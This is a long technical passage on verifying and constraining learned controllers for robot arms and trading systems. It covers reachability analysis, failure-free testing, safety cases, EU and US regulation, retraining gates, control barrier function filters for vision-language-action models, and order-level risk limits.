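A network can satisfy every rule its designers specified and still steer a machine into a collision, because each action changes the next input. Closed-loop verification therefore covers the machine and its surroundings as well as the network. The usual method, reachability analysis, calculates every state the system could reach.

We again use the small speed network and assume that the distance is between 1.0 and 1.2 metres. The worker approaches at any speed from 0 to 1.6 m/s, the arm follows each command immediately, and each cycle lasts 0.1 seconds.

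1. The tool bounds the network's output over the starting range. The speed lies between 0.75 and 1.0 m/s.
2. It moves the range forward by one cycle. The shortest distance is now 1.0 − 0.1 × (1.0 + 1.6) = 0.74 metres and the longest 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 1.125.
3. It checks the new range against the envelope. At 0.74 metres the network commands 0.43 m/s, while the separation formula permits about 0.62, and the rest of the range also passes.
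4. It repeats the calculation from the new range until it has covered the required time, or until the new range lies inside ranges it has already checked. In the latter case the proof holds for unlimited time.

The true range after one cycle is 0.765 to 1.10 metres, because an arm at 1.0 metres moves at 0.75 m/s, not 1.0 m/s. The calculated range is 5 centimetres too wide, and the next cycle starts from that wider range. Over many cycles the excess can grow until the range includes forbidden states that the arm could never reach, and the proof then fails even though the system is safe.

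Researchers had spent years proving properties of the ACAS Xu neural networks in isolation before a closed-loop analysis showed that the networks' advice could lead to a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) found starting positions from which this happened even when it assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and another that only flies straight.

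A developer can avoid the step-by-step calculation by training a second network to describe the safe set and using a tool to prove that the set is invariant. The first row of the table shows such problems, in which one combined network contains the controller, the certificate and the motion of the machine, and the state has two to six dimensions. An arm with six joints needs twelve dimensions for its joint angles and speeds alone, and including the worker adds more.

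Cameras make this harder because the proof needs a model of what the camera would see in every state. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for an aircraft that taxis by camera. A generator network produces an image of the runway from the aircraft's position and heading, and the controller acts on that image. Nine tools solved all 60 problems about the controller's output. But the results cover only images the generator can produce, which may not include glare on a wet runway.

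### Hours without a failure

Statistical evidence needs no model of the network or its surroundings. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of $p$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-pn}$. To claim with confidence $1-\delta$ that the rate is no higher than $p$, a developer needs a failure-free run so long that a system with rate $p$ would have managed it with probability $\delta$ at most:

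$$e^{-pn} \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is about 3, so showing a rate of at most one failure per million hours takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or roughly four months for 1,000 robots running continuously. If one failure happens, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

The formula also assumes that the test hours resemble later use and that someone notices every failure. A thousand arms running the same policy in similar factories are not quite a thousand independent trials, because low winter sun can dazzle all of them. If the four months run from May to August, the testing won't cover winter conditions.

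A market maker that trades on 250 days a year would need 12 years without a failure to show that it fails on at most one day in 1,000, and firms change their software long before then.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument about aircraft, where the target can be one failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing a thousand copies of the software at once would take about 340 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected having separate teams write several versions and multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. That calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, which no feasible test can establish at such low failure rates.

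*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

Some researchers reply that simulation can provide the miles. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously more often than real ones and then corrected the results for how rare that behaviour is. They report that this makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The correction depends on knowing how rare each dangerous behaviour is on real roads, and the simulation contains only the kinds of danger its designers modelled.

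Others point out that the formula ignores what the developer already knows. Suppose proofs and earlier tests make the engineers 90% sure that the arm fails once in 10 million hours, and they see a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it fail once in 100,000. About 75,000 hours without a failure then raise their confidence from 90% to 95%. If the flaw would cause a failure only once in 500,000 hours, the same increase takes about 390,000 hours. Most of the final confidence comes from the initial 90%, so the result depends on how well the engineers can justify that figure.

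Developers mostly rely on staged release. A robot arm can start at 0.25 m/s in one cell, where a failure does little harm, and move faster once it has a good record. That record is only partial evidence that the arm is safe at higher speeds, because stopping distances and forces change with speed. Developers can also count milder events, which are more common. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers after 56.7 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had far fewer crashes with injuries. That distance is about a fifth of the 275 million miles without a death needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars' death rate is no higher than human drivers'. The injury result supports a claim about deaths only if deaths fall along with injuries.

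Failure-free operation can support a claim of one failure per million hours for a large fleet of identical robots with stable software, but not a claim of one per billion. For a single firm's trading algorithm, it can support only very weak reliability claims.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks one large claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. For the robot arm, the main claim might be that a moving arm never reaches the worker, which the developer could support like this:

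- The scanner detects her before the protective separation distance of 1.05 metres. The evidence is a set of detection tests with different clothing, and the assumption is a clean lens.
- The arm stops within 0.3 seconds. The evidence is 500 measured stops with a 2-kilogram bracket, and the assumption is that the brakes wear no faster than expected.
- She approaches at no more than 1.6 m/s. The evidence is the ISO walking speed, and the assumption is that only trained adults enter the cell.

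An assessor then looks for gaps by asking whether the scanner detects a hand that comes over the top of the bench, who cleans the lens, and how anyone would know if they forgot.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case of this kind. It mainly covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that the developer must consider, and it requires an independent assessment, as well as measurements after release to check whether the safety case's assumptions hold. It does not set an acceptable accident rate or a number of test miles, so two developers can meet the standard with quite different levels of risk.

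A safety case can bring together evidence that is weak on its own, such as a proof for the stopping function and field data for the scanner. It can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the fatal hazard and left many others open, because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was "safe anyway".

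### Trading rules in the EU and the United States

EU law requires a trading firm to follow a process rather than provide a proof or meet a failure rate. The main requirements are in a set of technical standards called RTS 6. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives firms and national supervisors non-binding guidance on these standards in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

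Before deployment, a firm must run stress tests, scenario analysis and conformance tests, which check that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems. RTS 6 also requires a controlled deployment, in which the firm sets limits in advance on how many instruments and venues the new algorithm trades, on the price, value and number of its orders, and on its positions. This staged release reduces the damage if the tests missed something.

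In the stress test, the systems must handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. If the market maker's peak was 300 million messages in a day, it has to test with 600 million. This shows whether the computers can keep up, but not whether the algorithm makes sensible decisions in a crash. If those six months were quiet, even twice the peak may be less than the volume on a bad day.

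Every year the firm must assess and validate its systems, algorithms and strategies. ESMA expects it to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether it complies with each. The risk management function writes the assessment and senior management approves it, so the firm mostly reviews itself, although supervisors can ask to see the assessment.

ESMA also had to define what counts as a single trading strategy. Otherwise, a firm could treat its activity in many markets as one strategy and test it once, or claim to have thousands and test none of them properly.

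RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but ESMA wants supervisors to check how firms deal with AI in the annual assessment. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, based on a rule that compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of the algorithms. A general understanding seems a low bar for a neural network, because staff could have one and still be unable to predict what the model will do in an unusual market. The EU's AI Act adds little here, because its list of high-risk uses, which is reviewed every year, doesn't include AI-based algorithmic trading.

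In the United States, banks follow guidance on model risk that regulators revised in April 2026. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", but keeps other AI models in scope. The guidance would therefore normally cover a neural network that predicts the next price, but not an agent built on a language model. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

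Even for models within its scope, SR 26-2 is weaker than RTS 6. It sets no enforceable standards, is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before validation is complete. In that case, it suggests extra controls, such as limits on the model's use. Many high-frequency trading firms are not banks, so the guidance doesn't apply to them.

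### The EU's rules for robots that learn

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an independent "notified body" to assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers will no longer be able to certify these components alone. The same rule will apply to a learning system built into a machine if it performs a safety function.

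The Regulation also forbids self-evolving control systems from making a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", which is close to a legal version of the behaviour envelope.

The assessment rule applies to a learned policy only when it performs a safety function. If a vision-language-action model moves the arm but a conventional scanner and brake keep it away from the worker, the model probably doesn't need assessment by the notified body. If a neural network decides whether a person is present and the arm relies on it to stop, the network might need it. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term includes a network that its developer trained once and then froze. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep learned components out of the safety function.

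The AI Act, as passed in 2024, would also have classed such a safety component as high-risk AI and imposed a second set of duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026. It moved the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Under the compromise that the EU's Council and Parliament announced in May, machinery is largely exempt from direct application of the Act, and the Commission can add AI requirements through the Machinery Regulation instead.

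### What retraining does to a certificate

A proof about a network holds for one set of weights. Retraining may change every weight, so the verification tool has to run again. The test scenarios can be reused, but the old results don't carry over automatically. The count of failure-free hours also returns to zero unless the developer can show that the new version behaves like the old one where it matters.

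Frequent updates therefore limit the failure rate a developer can demonstrate. A thousand robots running continuously accumulate 168,000 hours in a week. If the developer retrains them weekly, a week without failures shows only that the current version fails at most once in about 56,000 hours. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per million hours would take nearly 18 times as much operation, and adding more weeks doesn't help because each week tests a different version.

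ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider new tests. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody tested. For machines, the test under EU law is whether the manufacturer foresaw the modification and whether it creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk. Anyone else who makes a substantial, unforeseen change takes on the manufacturer's duties.

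A developer who wants to keep retraining can put a promotion gate between training and deployment. The gate compares each new version with the one in use and allows deployment only if the new version performs about as well. Qin and colleagues tested such a gate on a simulated task in which two robot arms put a peg into a hole. The new and current versions each ran 30 fresh episodes, and the new version passed if its average reward, a score for progress on the task, was no more than 10% below the current version's.

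In each of four runs, the researchers replaced three candidates with versions damaged by adding random noise to the weights. The gate rejected all 12. The researchers point out that this was nearly certain in advance, because they had chosen enough noise to reduce the reward by well over 10%, and the measured losses were 16 to 36%. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged candidates on average, with rates of 0, 0, 40 and 50% in the four runs. Some of these candidates may have become worse in training, so some of these rejections may have been correct.

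Without a gate, the damaged versions reduced the reward by 14.5% on average, and performance usually recovered after about one more round of training. Qin and colleagues also tried rollback, which deploys every candidate and restores the previous version if the reward falls more than 15% below its recent median. It caught nine of the 12 damaged versions. The three it missed were all in one run, where the reward fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, too little to trigger it. In another test with weaker noise, the mildest damage never triggered rollback.

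ESMA's warning about small changes applies here because the gate compares each candidate with the current version, not with the one the assessor originally certified. Five successive updates that each lose just under 10% would all pass, but would leave the robot with about 59% of its original reward. Comparing every candidate with the certified version as well would prevent this.

Reward is also a poor measure of safety. In the same study, a safety filter removed almost all violations on most tasks by stopping the robot from doing its work. A single score for either reward or safety can therefore miss a serious problem with the other. Thirty episodes are far too few to assess the risk of rare accidents. By the formula for failure-free operation, 30 episodes without a collision show only that collisions happen in at most about one episode in ten.

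Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) also tested a procedure with more stages in *Governed Capability Evolution*. They checked each candidate in a sandbox and then in shadow mode, where it runs alongside the current version without controlling the robot. Shadow mode revealed the 40% of regressions that the sandbox had missed. With all the stages in place, no unsafe version became active in six rounds of updates. When every update went straight into use, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. The full procedure lowered the success rate from 72.9% to 67.4%. When a version deteriorated after activation, rollback worked in about 80% of cases.

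These experiments also took place in simulation. In shadow mode, the candidate sees only situations that the current version brings about, so it never has to deal with the results of its own actions. A trading firm has the same problem when it runs a new algorithm on live prices without sending its orders, because other traders can't respond to them.

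## Hard limits in a robot's control layer

Each time a developer retrains a robot's policy, the new version needs new tests and proofs. A speed limit in the motor electronics stays valid throughout, because it applies to whichever policy is running. Robot builders therefore place hard limits below the policy, where every command has to pass through them and retraining can't alter them. There are usually three layers:

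| Layer | Information it uses | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | positions of the arm, nearby objects and people | change the direction or speed of a motion |
| Speed and force limits in the drives | joint angles, joint speeds, motor currents | slow a joint, cap its torque or trigger a stop |
| Torque-off circuit | one on/off signal | remove the torque from all motors |

If the policy swings the arm towards the worker's face, a safety filter that has her position can steer the arm around her. The drives, which are the electronics that feed current to the motors, measure only how each joint turns and how much current its motor draws, so they can only keep the swing slow and weak. The torque-off circuit takes no measurements and receives only a signal that permits motion or doesn't.

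### Why the lowest layer is the easiest to verify

A drive turns a motor by switching power transistors on and off thousands of times a second. The torque-off circuit blocks the switching pulses, and without them the motor can't produce torque, whatever the software commands. The signal that permits torque normally arrives on two separate wires, and both must carry a voltage for the motors to get torque. A technician can test all four on/off combinations in a minute. A broken wire cuts the torque, and if a component in one channel fails, the other can still cut it.

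Engineers can list the ways each part of such a circuit can fail, look up how often each failure happens, and calculate a failure rate for the whole circuit. Safety functions on industrial robots are commonly designed to meet performance level d in ISO 13849, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Nobody can calculate such a rate for a learned policy, because its failures don't come from worn-out parts.

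A speed limit in the drive is harder to verify, but it only compares the measured speed with a stored maximum. To verify a safety filter, an assessor has to examine the geometric model of the arm, the software that calculates the permitted action, and the cameras that supply the positions.

The simpler layers also need stricter limits. Suppose the arm's tool may move at no more than 0.25 m/s, and a drive can limit only the turning speed of the shoulder joint. With the arm stretched out, the tool is 0.8 metres from the shoulder, so the joint may turn at no more than 0.31 radians per second (about 18 degrees per second). When the arm folds and the tool is only 0.3 metres away, the same limit holds the tool to 0.09 m/s, little more than a third of the permitted speed. A controller that calculates the tool's speed from all the joint angles can allow the full 0.25 m/s in either position, but someone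 then has to verify that calculation too.

Force limits have a similar problem. A torque of 88 newton-metres at the shoulder pushes with 110 N, the proposed impact limit for the breastbone, at a distance of 0.8 metres. At 0.3 metres it pushes with 293 N. The motor also needs torque just to hold the arm up, and the drive can't separate this from the torque that presses against a person unless it has a model of the arm's weight. A torque limit also doesn't take away the momentum of an arm already moving, so the arm needs a speed limit as well.

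Removing the torque is the crudest way to stop a robot arm. An electric current normally holds the arm's spring-loaded brakes open, and without it they close and keep the arm from falling. But the arm can sag before the brakes grip, and it can no longer steer away from people or objects. Most stops therefore begin with controlled braking, and the circuit removes the torque once the arm has stopped.

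### Control barrier functions

Most safety filters for robots use a control barrier function $h$, which turns negative when the robot leaves the safe set. Checking that $h$ is still positive would be too late, since the arm could be one centimetre from the edge and moving fast. The filter therefore limits how quickly $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a function that is zero when $h$ is zero and grows with $h$. This lets $h$ fall quickly when the arm is far from the edge but not at all when the arm is at the edge, so the arm can't cross it.

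Suppose the arm is 0.5 metres from a steel post and must stay at least 0.2 metres away. Then $h$ is the distance minus 0.2, which gives 0.3 metres. Let $\alpha(h)$ be $2h$, with the 2 measured per second. If the arm approaches the post at speed $v$, $h$ falls at the same rate, so the condition is

$$-v \ge -2 \times 0.3 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad v \le 0.6 \text{ m/s}$$

The policy commands 1.0 m/s and the filter reduces it to 0.6 m/s. At a distance of 0.3 metres the arm may move at 0.2 m/s, and at 0.2 metres it must stop. If the policy keeps commanding motion towards the post, the arm keeps slowing, and after one second it is 0.24 metres from the post.

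An arm moves in more than one direction, so the filter has to choose among many permitted actions. It takes the one closest to what the policy wanted:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

This is a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. If the policy commands 1.0 m/s towards the post and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the post to 0.6 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. With a single constraint, the filter can use one formula, which takes a fixed time to calculate. With several, it usually needs a solver that repeats its steps until the result is good enough, and someone has to show that the solver always finishes before the deadline.

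The filter corrects only the next action and doesn't plan. If the post stands directly between the arm and its target tray, the nearest permitted action may be to stop in front of the post.

### Braking, delay and the case with no permitted action

The calculation above assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. The arm in the earlier examples brakes at 3.3 m/s², so it needs 0.15 metres to stop from 1.0 m/s. If the designer had chosen $\alpha(h) = 10h$, the filter would not reduce a speed of 1.0 m/s until the arm was 0.3 metres from the post. Even with full braking from there, the arm would stop 0.15 metres from the post, 5 centimetres too close.

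The filter also runs in steps, and each command stays in force until the next one. At 20 steps a second, an arm at 1.0 m/s covers 5 centimetres between commands. Designers can write the condition for one step at a time:

$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{\text{now}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and 20 steps a second, $h$ may shrink from 0.30 to 0.27 metres in one step. That is 3 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, or 0.6 m/s as before.

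To account for both effects, the designer can subtract the braking distance and the distance travelled during the delay $\tau$:

$$h = d - d_{min} - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

These terms also appear in the separation-distance formula, but the filter recalculates them every cycle. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s and 0.5 metres from the post has $h = 0.5 - 0.2 - 0.1 - 0.15 = 0.05$. As long as $h$ isn't negative and the post stays where it is, full braking keeps the arm far enough away, so at least one permitted action remains.

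At 0.42 metres and the same speed, $h$ is −0.03. No permitted action is left, because even full braking would stop the arm only 17 centimetres from the post. A correct filter never lets the arm move itself into this state, but the surroundings can put it there, for example if a crate hid the post until the last moment.

A person can also approach faster than the arm can retreat. In the simple example with $h = 0.3$, suppose the post is replaced by a worker walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s. The arm's own approach speed must then be at most $0.6 - 1.6 = -1.0$ m/s, so it has to back away at 1.0 m/s or faster. If it can't, it cannot satisfy the condition.

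Constraints that can each be satisfied alone can also rule out every action when combined. Suppose a hand approaches the arm from the left at 0.5 m/s while a post stands on its right, and the arm has 0.1 metres to spare on each side. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the arm must move right at 0.3 m/s or more to satisfy the hand constraint, but at 0.2 m/s or less to satisfy the post constraint. The designer has to decide in advance what the filter does in this case. It can stop the arm or relax the post constraint, since hitting a post is better than hitting a hand.

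### Filters for vision-language-action models

A control barrier function needs distances, so a robot whose vision-language-action model takes in camera images also needs a perception system to find the obstacles in those images and measure where they are. That system must also recognise which object the robot is supposed to touch, because a filter that keeps the gripper 20 centimetres away from everything would prevent it from picking up a bracket.

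Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, fitted a filter called AEGIS to an existing model, π0.5, without retraining it. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and looks at the scene, and then names the one obstacle most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras turn that part of the image into a cloud of points in space.
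3. The software removes stray points and encloses the rest in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand.
4. A control barrier function keeps the two ellipsoids apart by changing the model's commands as little as possible.

Hu and colleagues also built a benchmark, SafeLIBERO, which adds an obstacle to 16 simulated robot-arm tasks, either near the target object or directly in the arm's path. Each of the 32 resulting scenarios has 50 randomised runs, for a total of 1,600. The researchers tested the filter once with the hand limited to straight-line movements and once with rotation also allowed.

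| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision, no rotation | 18.7% | 77.9% |
| Runs without a collision, with rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed, no rotation | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Tasks completed, with rotation | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter's calculation took 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the cycle. The robot also completed more tasks on average, partly because it no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid the object it was looking for. But in the group of longest tasks, completion with rotation fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues also tried the filter on a real arm in two tasks, but they show those results in a video without collision counts.

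Hu and colleagues prove that the robot's hand cannot hit the obstacle, yet the hand or another part of the arm hit something in 22 to 31% of the runs. The proof assumes that the system has picked the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids enclose the obstacle and the hand. In the tests, the vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the detector got the object's location wrong. The clean-up step discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which can cut off part of a real obstacle. The proof also covers only the hand, so the elbow can still hit things.

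The filter also affected the policy. To avoid an obstacle, the filter sometimes lifted the arm higher than it had usually been in the training data, and the policy then behaved erratically and didn't recover. A developer therefore has to test the policy and filter together, because tests of the policy alone don't show how it will behave with a filter.

### Tracking obstacles that move

A large vision-language model is too slow to name the obstacle at every step, so filters of this kind run it once, before the robot starts. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter intended to remove this limitation. It identifies the target object from the vision-language-action model's own calculations and treats everything else in the scene as an obstacle.

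Such a model contains many attention heads, small units that give more weight to some parts of the image than to others. Park and colleagues found one in π0.5 whose weight falls mostly on the object the robot is about to approach. Reading it takes 0.8 milliseconds, because the model has already done most of the calculation. The filter adds up the head's weights over recent frames and exempts the object with the highest density of weight. If no object has a clearly higher density than the others, the filter exempts none.

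A fast tracker updates each object's position at every step. The shapes stay fixed from the start because fitting new ellipsoids every time would take too long. If the optimisation has no solution, the filter commands zero motion.

Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared their filter with one that receives the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updates it. The comparison filter stands in for designs such as AEGIS. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the results were:

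| | No filter | Obstacle fixed at the start | Attention-guided filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, obstacle stands still | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Collisions, obstacle moves | 76% | 71% | 27% |
| Task completed without a collision, obstacle moves | 21% | 26% | 56% |

Once the obstacle moved, a filter that used its outdated position was hardly better than no filter. When the obstacle was stationary, the attention-guided filter had somewhat more collisions than the comparison filter, which had exact data from the simulator. The test was fairly easy, since each obstacle moved in a straight line for 1.5 seconds, more slowly than the arm, and then stopped.

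The filter's steps together took 49.3 milliseconds on average, and the robot's cycle allows 50. This is very tight for a hard real-time system because it leaves almost no room for slower cycles, and Park and colleagues don't give a worst case. The segmentation network that finds the objects took 19.3 milliseconds, and the optimisation, with one constraint per obstacle, took 11.4. They suggest a lighter network or lower image resolution to save time.

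Using the policy's attention to identify the target and exempt it also makes the filter depend on the component it is supposed to restrain. If the policy moves the robot toward a glass instead of the bracket, its attention is probably on the glass, so the filter stops protecting the glass.

Like AEGIS, this filter covers only the robot's hand. The policy commands where the hand should go, and a lower controller decides how the joints get it there, so the filter has no control over the elbow. Park and colleagues conclude that protecting the whole arm would require either modelling that controller or moving the filter to a lower level. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) addresses filtering for several parts of the arm at once. Park and colleagues also relaxed the mathematical condition for keeping two ellipsoids apart, and call the result a practical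 safety margin rather than a formal certificate.

### Checking a whole chunk of actions

A checker can also examine a whole action chunk before the robot starts it, so the check can take much longer than one that runs at every step.

In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate whether a proposed chunk of actions is good enough to execute, given the instruction, the camera image and the robot's state. If the model rejects the chunk, the policy proposes another, up to a set number of attempts. Each check took 183.9 milliseconds on average. In simulated tasks, the checker raised the average success rate from 30.79% to 37.62%.

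The checker let through 2% of the chunks it should have rejected. It is useful for improving a policy, but it isn't a hard limit, because it is another learned model with no known bound on its errors. Sun and colleagues trained it on a score that combines task progress with penalties for collisions and dropped objects. A rejected chunk may therefore be dangerous or merely unhelpful, so the 2% isn't a rate of missed collisions.

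A fixed check can also examine a chunk. A program can calculate the arm's path through all 50 motions, compare it with a map of the fixed objects in the cell, and confirm that the arm could brake safely from every point. This can keep the arm from hitting posts and walls, but the worker can move while the arm executes the chunk, so the checks that protect people still have to run in every cycle.

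### A filter that removed violations and stopped the robot

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) first reported in *Learning Without Losing Identity* that a safety filter, which took only 2.3 milliseconds per decision, cut the share of simulated episodes with unsafe actions from 11.8% to zero. In a revised version of the paper, they compared the code with its description, ran a new experiment and withdrew the claim.

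The filter had four rules. It capped the speed of a command, kept the hand inside a box-shaped workspace, kept it out of a forbidden zone, and applied a "force limit" of 20 newtons. The code computed the force figure by multiplying the size of the commanded movement by 15, without measuring any force, so this rule was really a second speed limit. The filter removed only the outward part of a movement near the edge of the workspace, but replaced the entire command with zero near the forbidden zone.

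For the new experiment, Qin and colleagues ran each of six tasks for 50 episodes with the filter on and 50 with it off. They inserted three kinds of unsafe commands: excessive speed, movement towards the edge of the workspace, and sudden downward force. This time they also recorded whether the robot completed its task.

| Task | Violations, filter off | Violations, filter on | Reduction | Commands replaced with zero | Success, off / on |
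|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 / 0% |
| Place an object | 9,165 | 70 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 0 / 0% |
| Stack two objects | 10,072 | 0 | 100% | 99.8% | 0 / 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 8,469 | 152 | 98.2% | 98.0% | 0 / 0% |
| Sort three objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 / 0% |
| Insert a peg with two arms | 6,099 | 3,973 | 34.9% | 75.1% | 2 / 0% |

On five tasks, the filter removed 98.2 to 100% of the violations by keeping the robot almost still. Most of its interventions blocked the robot's movement, although the system's documentation described them as small corrections.

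The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they appear. Four of the tasks ran with random policies, which would have failed anyway, and the trained policy for stacking also failed without the filter. Only the two-arm task ever succeeded without the filter, in one episode out of 50 (2%). The share of commands that the filter replaced with zero, 75 to 100%, is much better evidence, because a robot can't do its work without most of its commands.

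Qin and colleagues found two separate defects. One was a misplaced forbidden zone, 10 centimetres wide and centred on the origin of the coordinate system. The code added a margin of 8 centimetres on every side, which made a 26-centimetre square in the middle of the space the hand had to pass through. A developer could have caught this by replaying a movement known to be safe and checking that the filter allowed it.

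The other defect was that the filter never received the hand's real position. The original evaluation program looked up the position under a name that the simulator never used, and substituted zeros when the lookup failed. The filter therefore always placed the hand at the origin, inside the forbidden zone, and blocked every command. A test comparing the hand's position in the filter and the simulator would have failed immediately. In the new experiment, Qin and colleagues supplied the real positions, so the misplaced zone alone accounts for the blocked commands in the table.

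In the two-arm task, the filter checked only the first arm's hand, so it missed unsafe movements of the second arm. It also did not cover forces between the two arms. These two gaps are why 3,973 violations remained.

The original evaluation counted violations, blocked actions and computing time, so a filter that blocks everything would do well on violations and computing time. Qin and colleagues diagnose this problem in their own system and do not say how common it is, but any evaluation that leaves out task completion can have the same problem. Hu and colleagues and Park and colleagues avoided it by reporting completed tasks alongside collisions.

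### When the estimated position is wrong

Even a correctly built filter enforces its limit only on the state it estimates from its sensors. Suppose the cameras place the worker's hand 15 centimetres farther from the arm than it is. A filter with a minimum distance of 20 centimetres then stops the arm when the estimated distance reaches 20, but the hand is actually 5 centimetres away. The filter's log shows no violation because the calculated value of $h$ never falls below zero.

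Designers can add an error margin. If the measured distance may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the filter uses

$$h = \hat{d} - \varepsilon - d_{min}$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the estimate. In the example with the post, a margin of 10 centimetres reduces $h$ from 0.3 to 0.2 metres and the permitted speed from 0.6 to 0.4 m/s. The margin should also grow with the age of the image, because people keep moving. So the cost is a slower arm or a larger cell.

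A margin works only if someone can say how large the error might be. A depth camera's measurement error has a reasonable limit under known conditions. But if a network fails to detect a hand, no margin around the objects it did detect will help.

Designers can instead use certified sensors, such as safety laser scanners. A scanner sweeps a beam across a plane and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. It has a known response time and detects its own faults. Because it doesn't need to classify objects, it can't mistake a person for a cart, but it also stops the arm for every cart. If it scans at leg height, it misses a hand that reaches over the bench. It also can't distinguish a worker who is waiting for a bracket from one who has walked into the arm's path, so the arm has to keep the full separation distance from both, which rules out handing over brackets at full speed.

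The remaining option is to set limits that need no information about the surroundings. Joint sensors are enough to keep the arm inside a fixed box and below a fixed speed. At 0.25 m/s, the arm in the earlier example can hit the worker's chest without exceeding the impact limit, even if every camera has failed. But it takes four times as long to cover a given distance as at 1.0 m/s. The impact limit assumes blunt contact, so it doesn't cover a bracket with a sharp edge. The arm would also need to move more slowly where it could hit the worker's head.

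Builders can combine these options so that each one's drawback applies only some of the time. The scanner allows 1.0 m/s while nobody is nearby, and the drives hold the arm to 0.25 m/s when someone is. The camera-based filter runs on top of both, steering the arm around people and objects. If the filter fails to detect the worker's hand, the arm hits it at no more than 0.25 m/s. But the arm can hit an undetected glass jar at 1.0 m/s when nobody is nearby, because the lower layers have no information about jars.

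## Hard limits on a trading system's orders

A trading order may pass through checks at three companies: the trading firm, its broker and the exchange. A robot's hard limits, by contrast, all sit in one machine. *FinHardBench* (2026), a benchmark for designing trading hardware, describes the usual sequence inside the firm. The system receives market data, decodes them, rebuilds the exchange's list of waiting orders, computes a trading signal, checks the risk and sends the order. Because the risk check is a separate step after the signal, it works the same way whether the signal came from a neural network or a hand-written rule.

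If the firm isn't a member of the exchange, the order then goes to a broker that is, and the broker runs its own checks. The exchange checks the order again before it can trade. The UK's market regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires exchanges to limit the price, value and volume of each order. Its rule, *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, was inherited from EU law.

The market maker's own checks might look like this for a share that trades at about $100:

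| Control | Example setting | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | within 5% of the last trade | an order to buy at 999.90 instead of 99.99 |
| Maximum order volume | 10,000 shares | an order for 100,000 shares |
| Maximum order value | $1 million | 8,000 shares of another company at $400 each |
| Message limit | 2,000 messages a second | a loop that keeps changing the same order |
| Repeated-execution throttle | 1,000 repeats, then the system is off until a person re-enables it | a strategy that keeps buying after it has finished its job |
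| Credit and position limits | $50 million in total | an order that would take the total above this |

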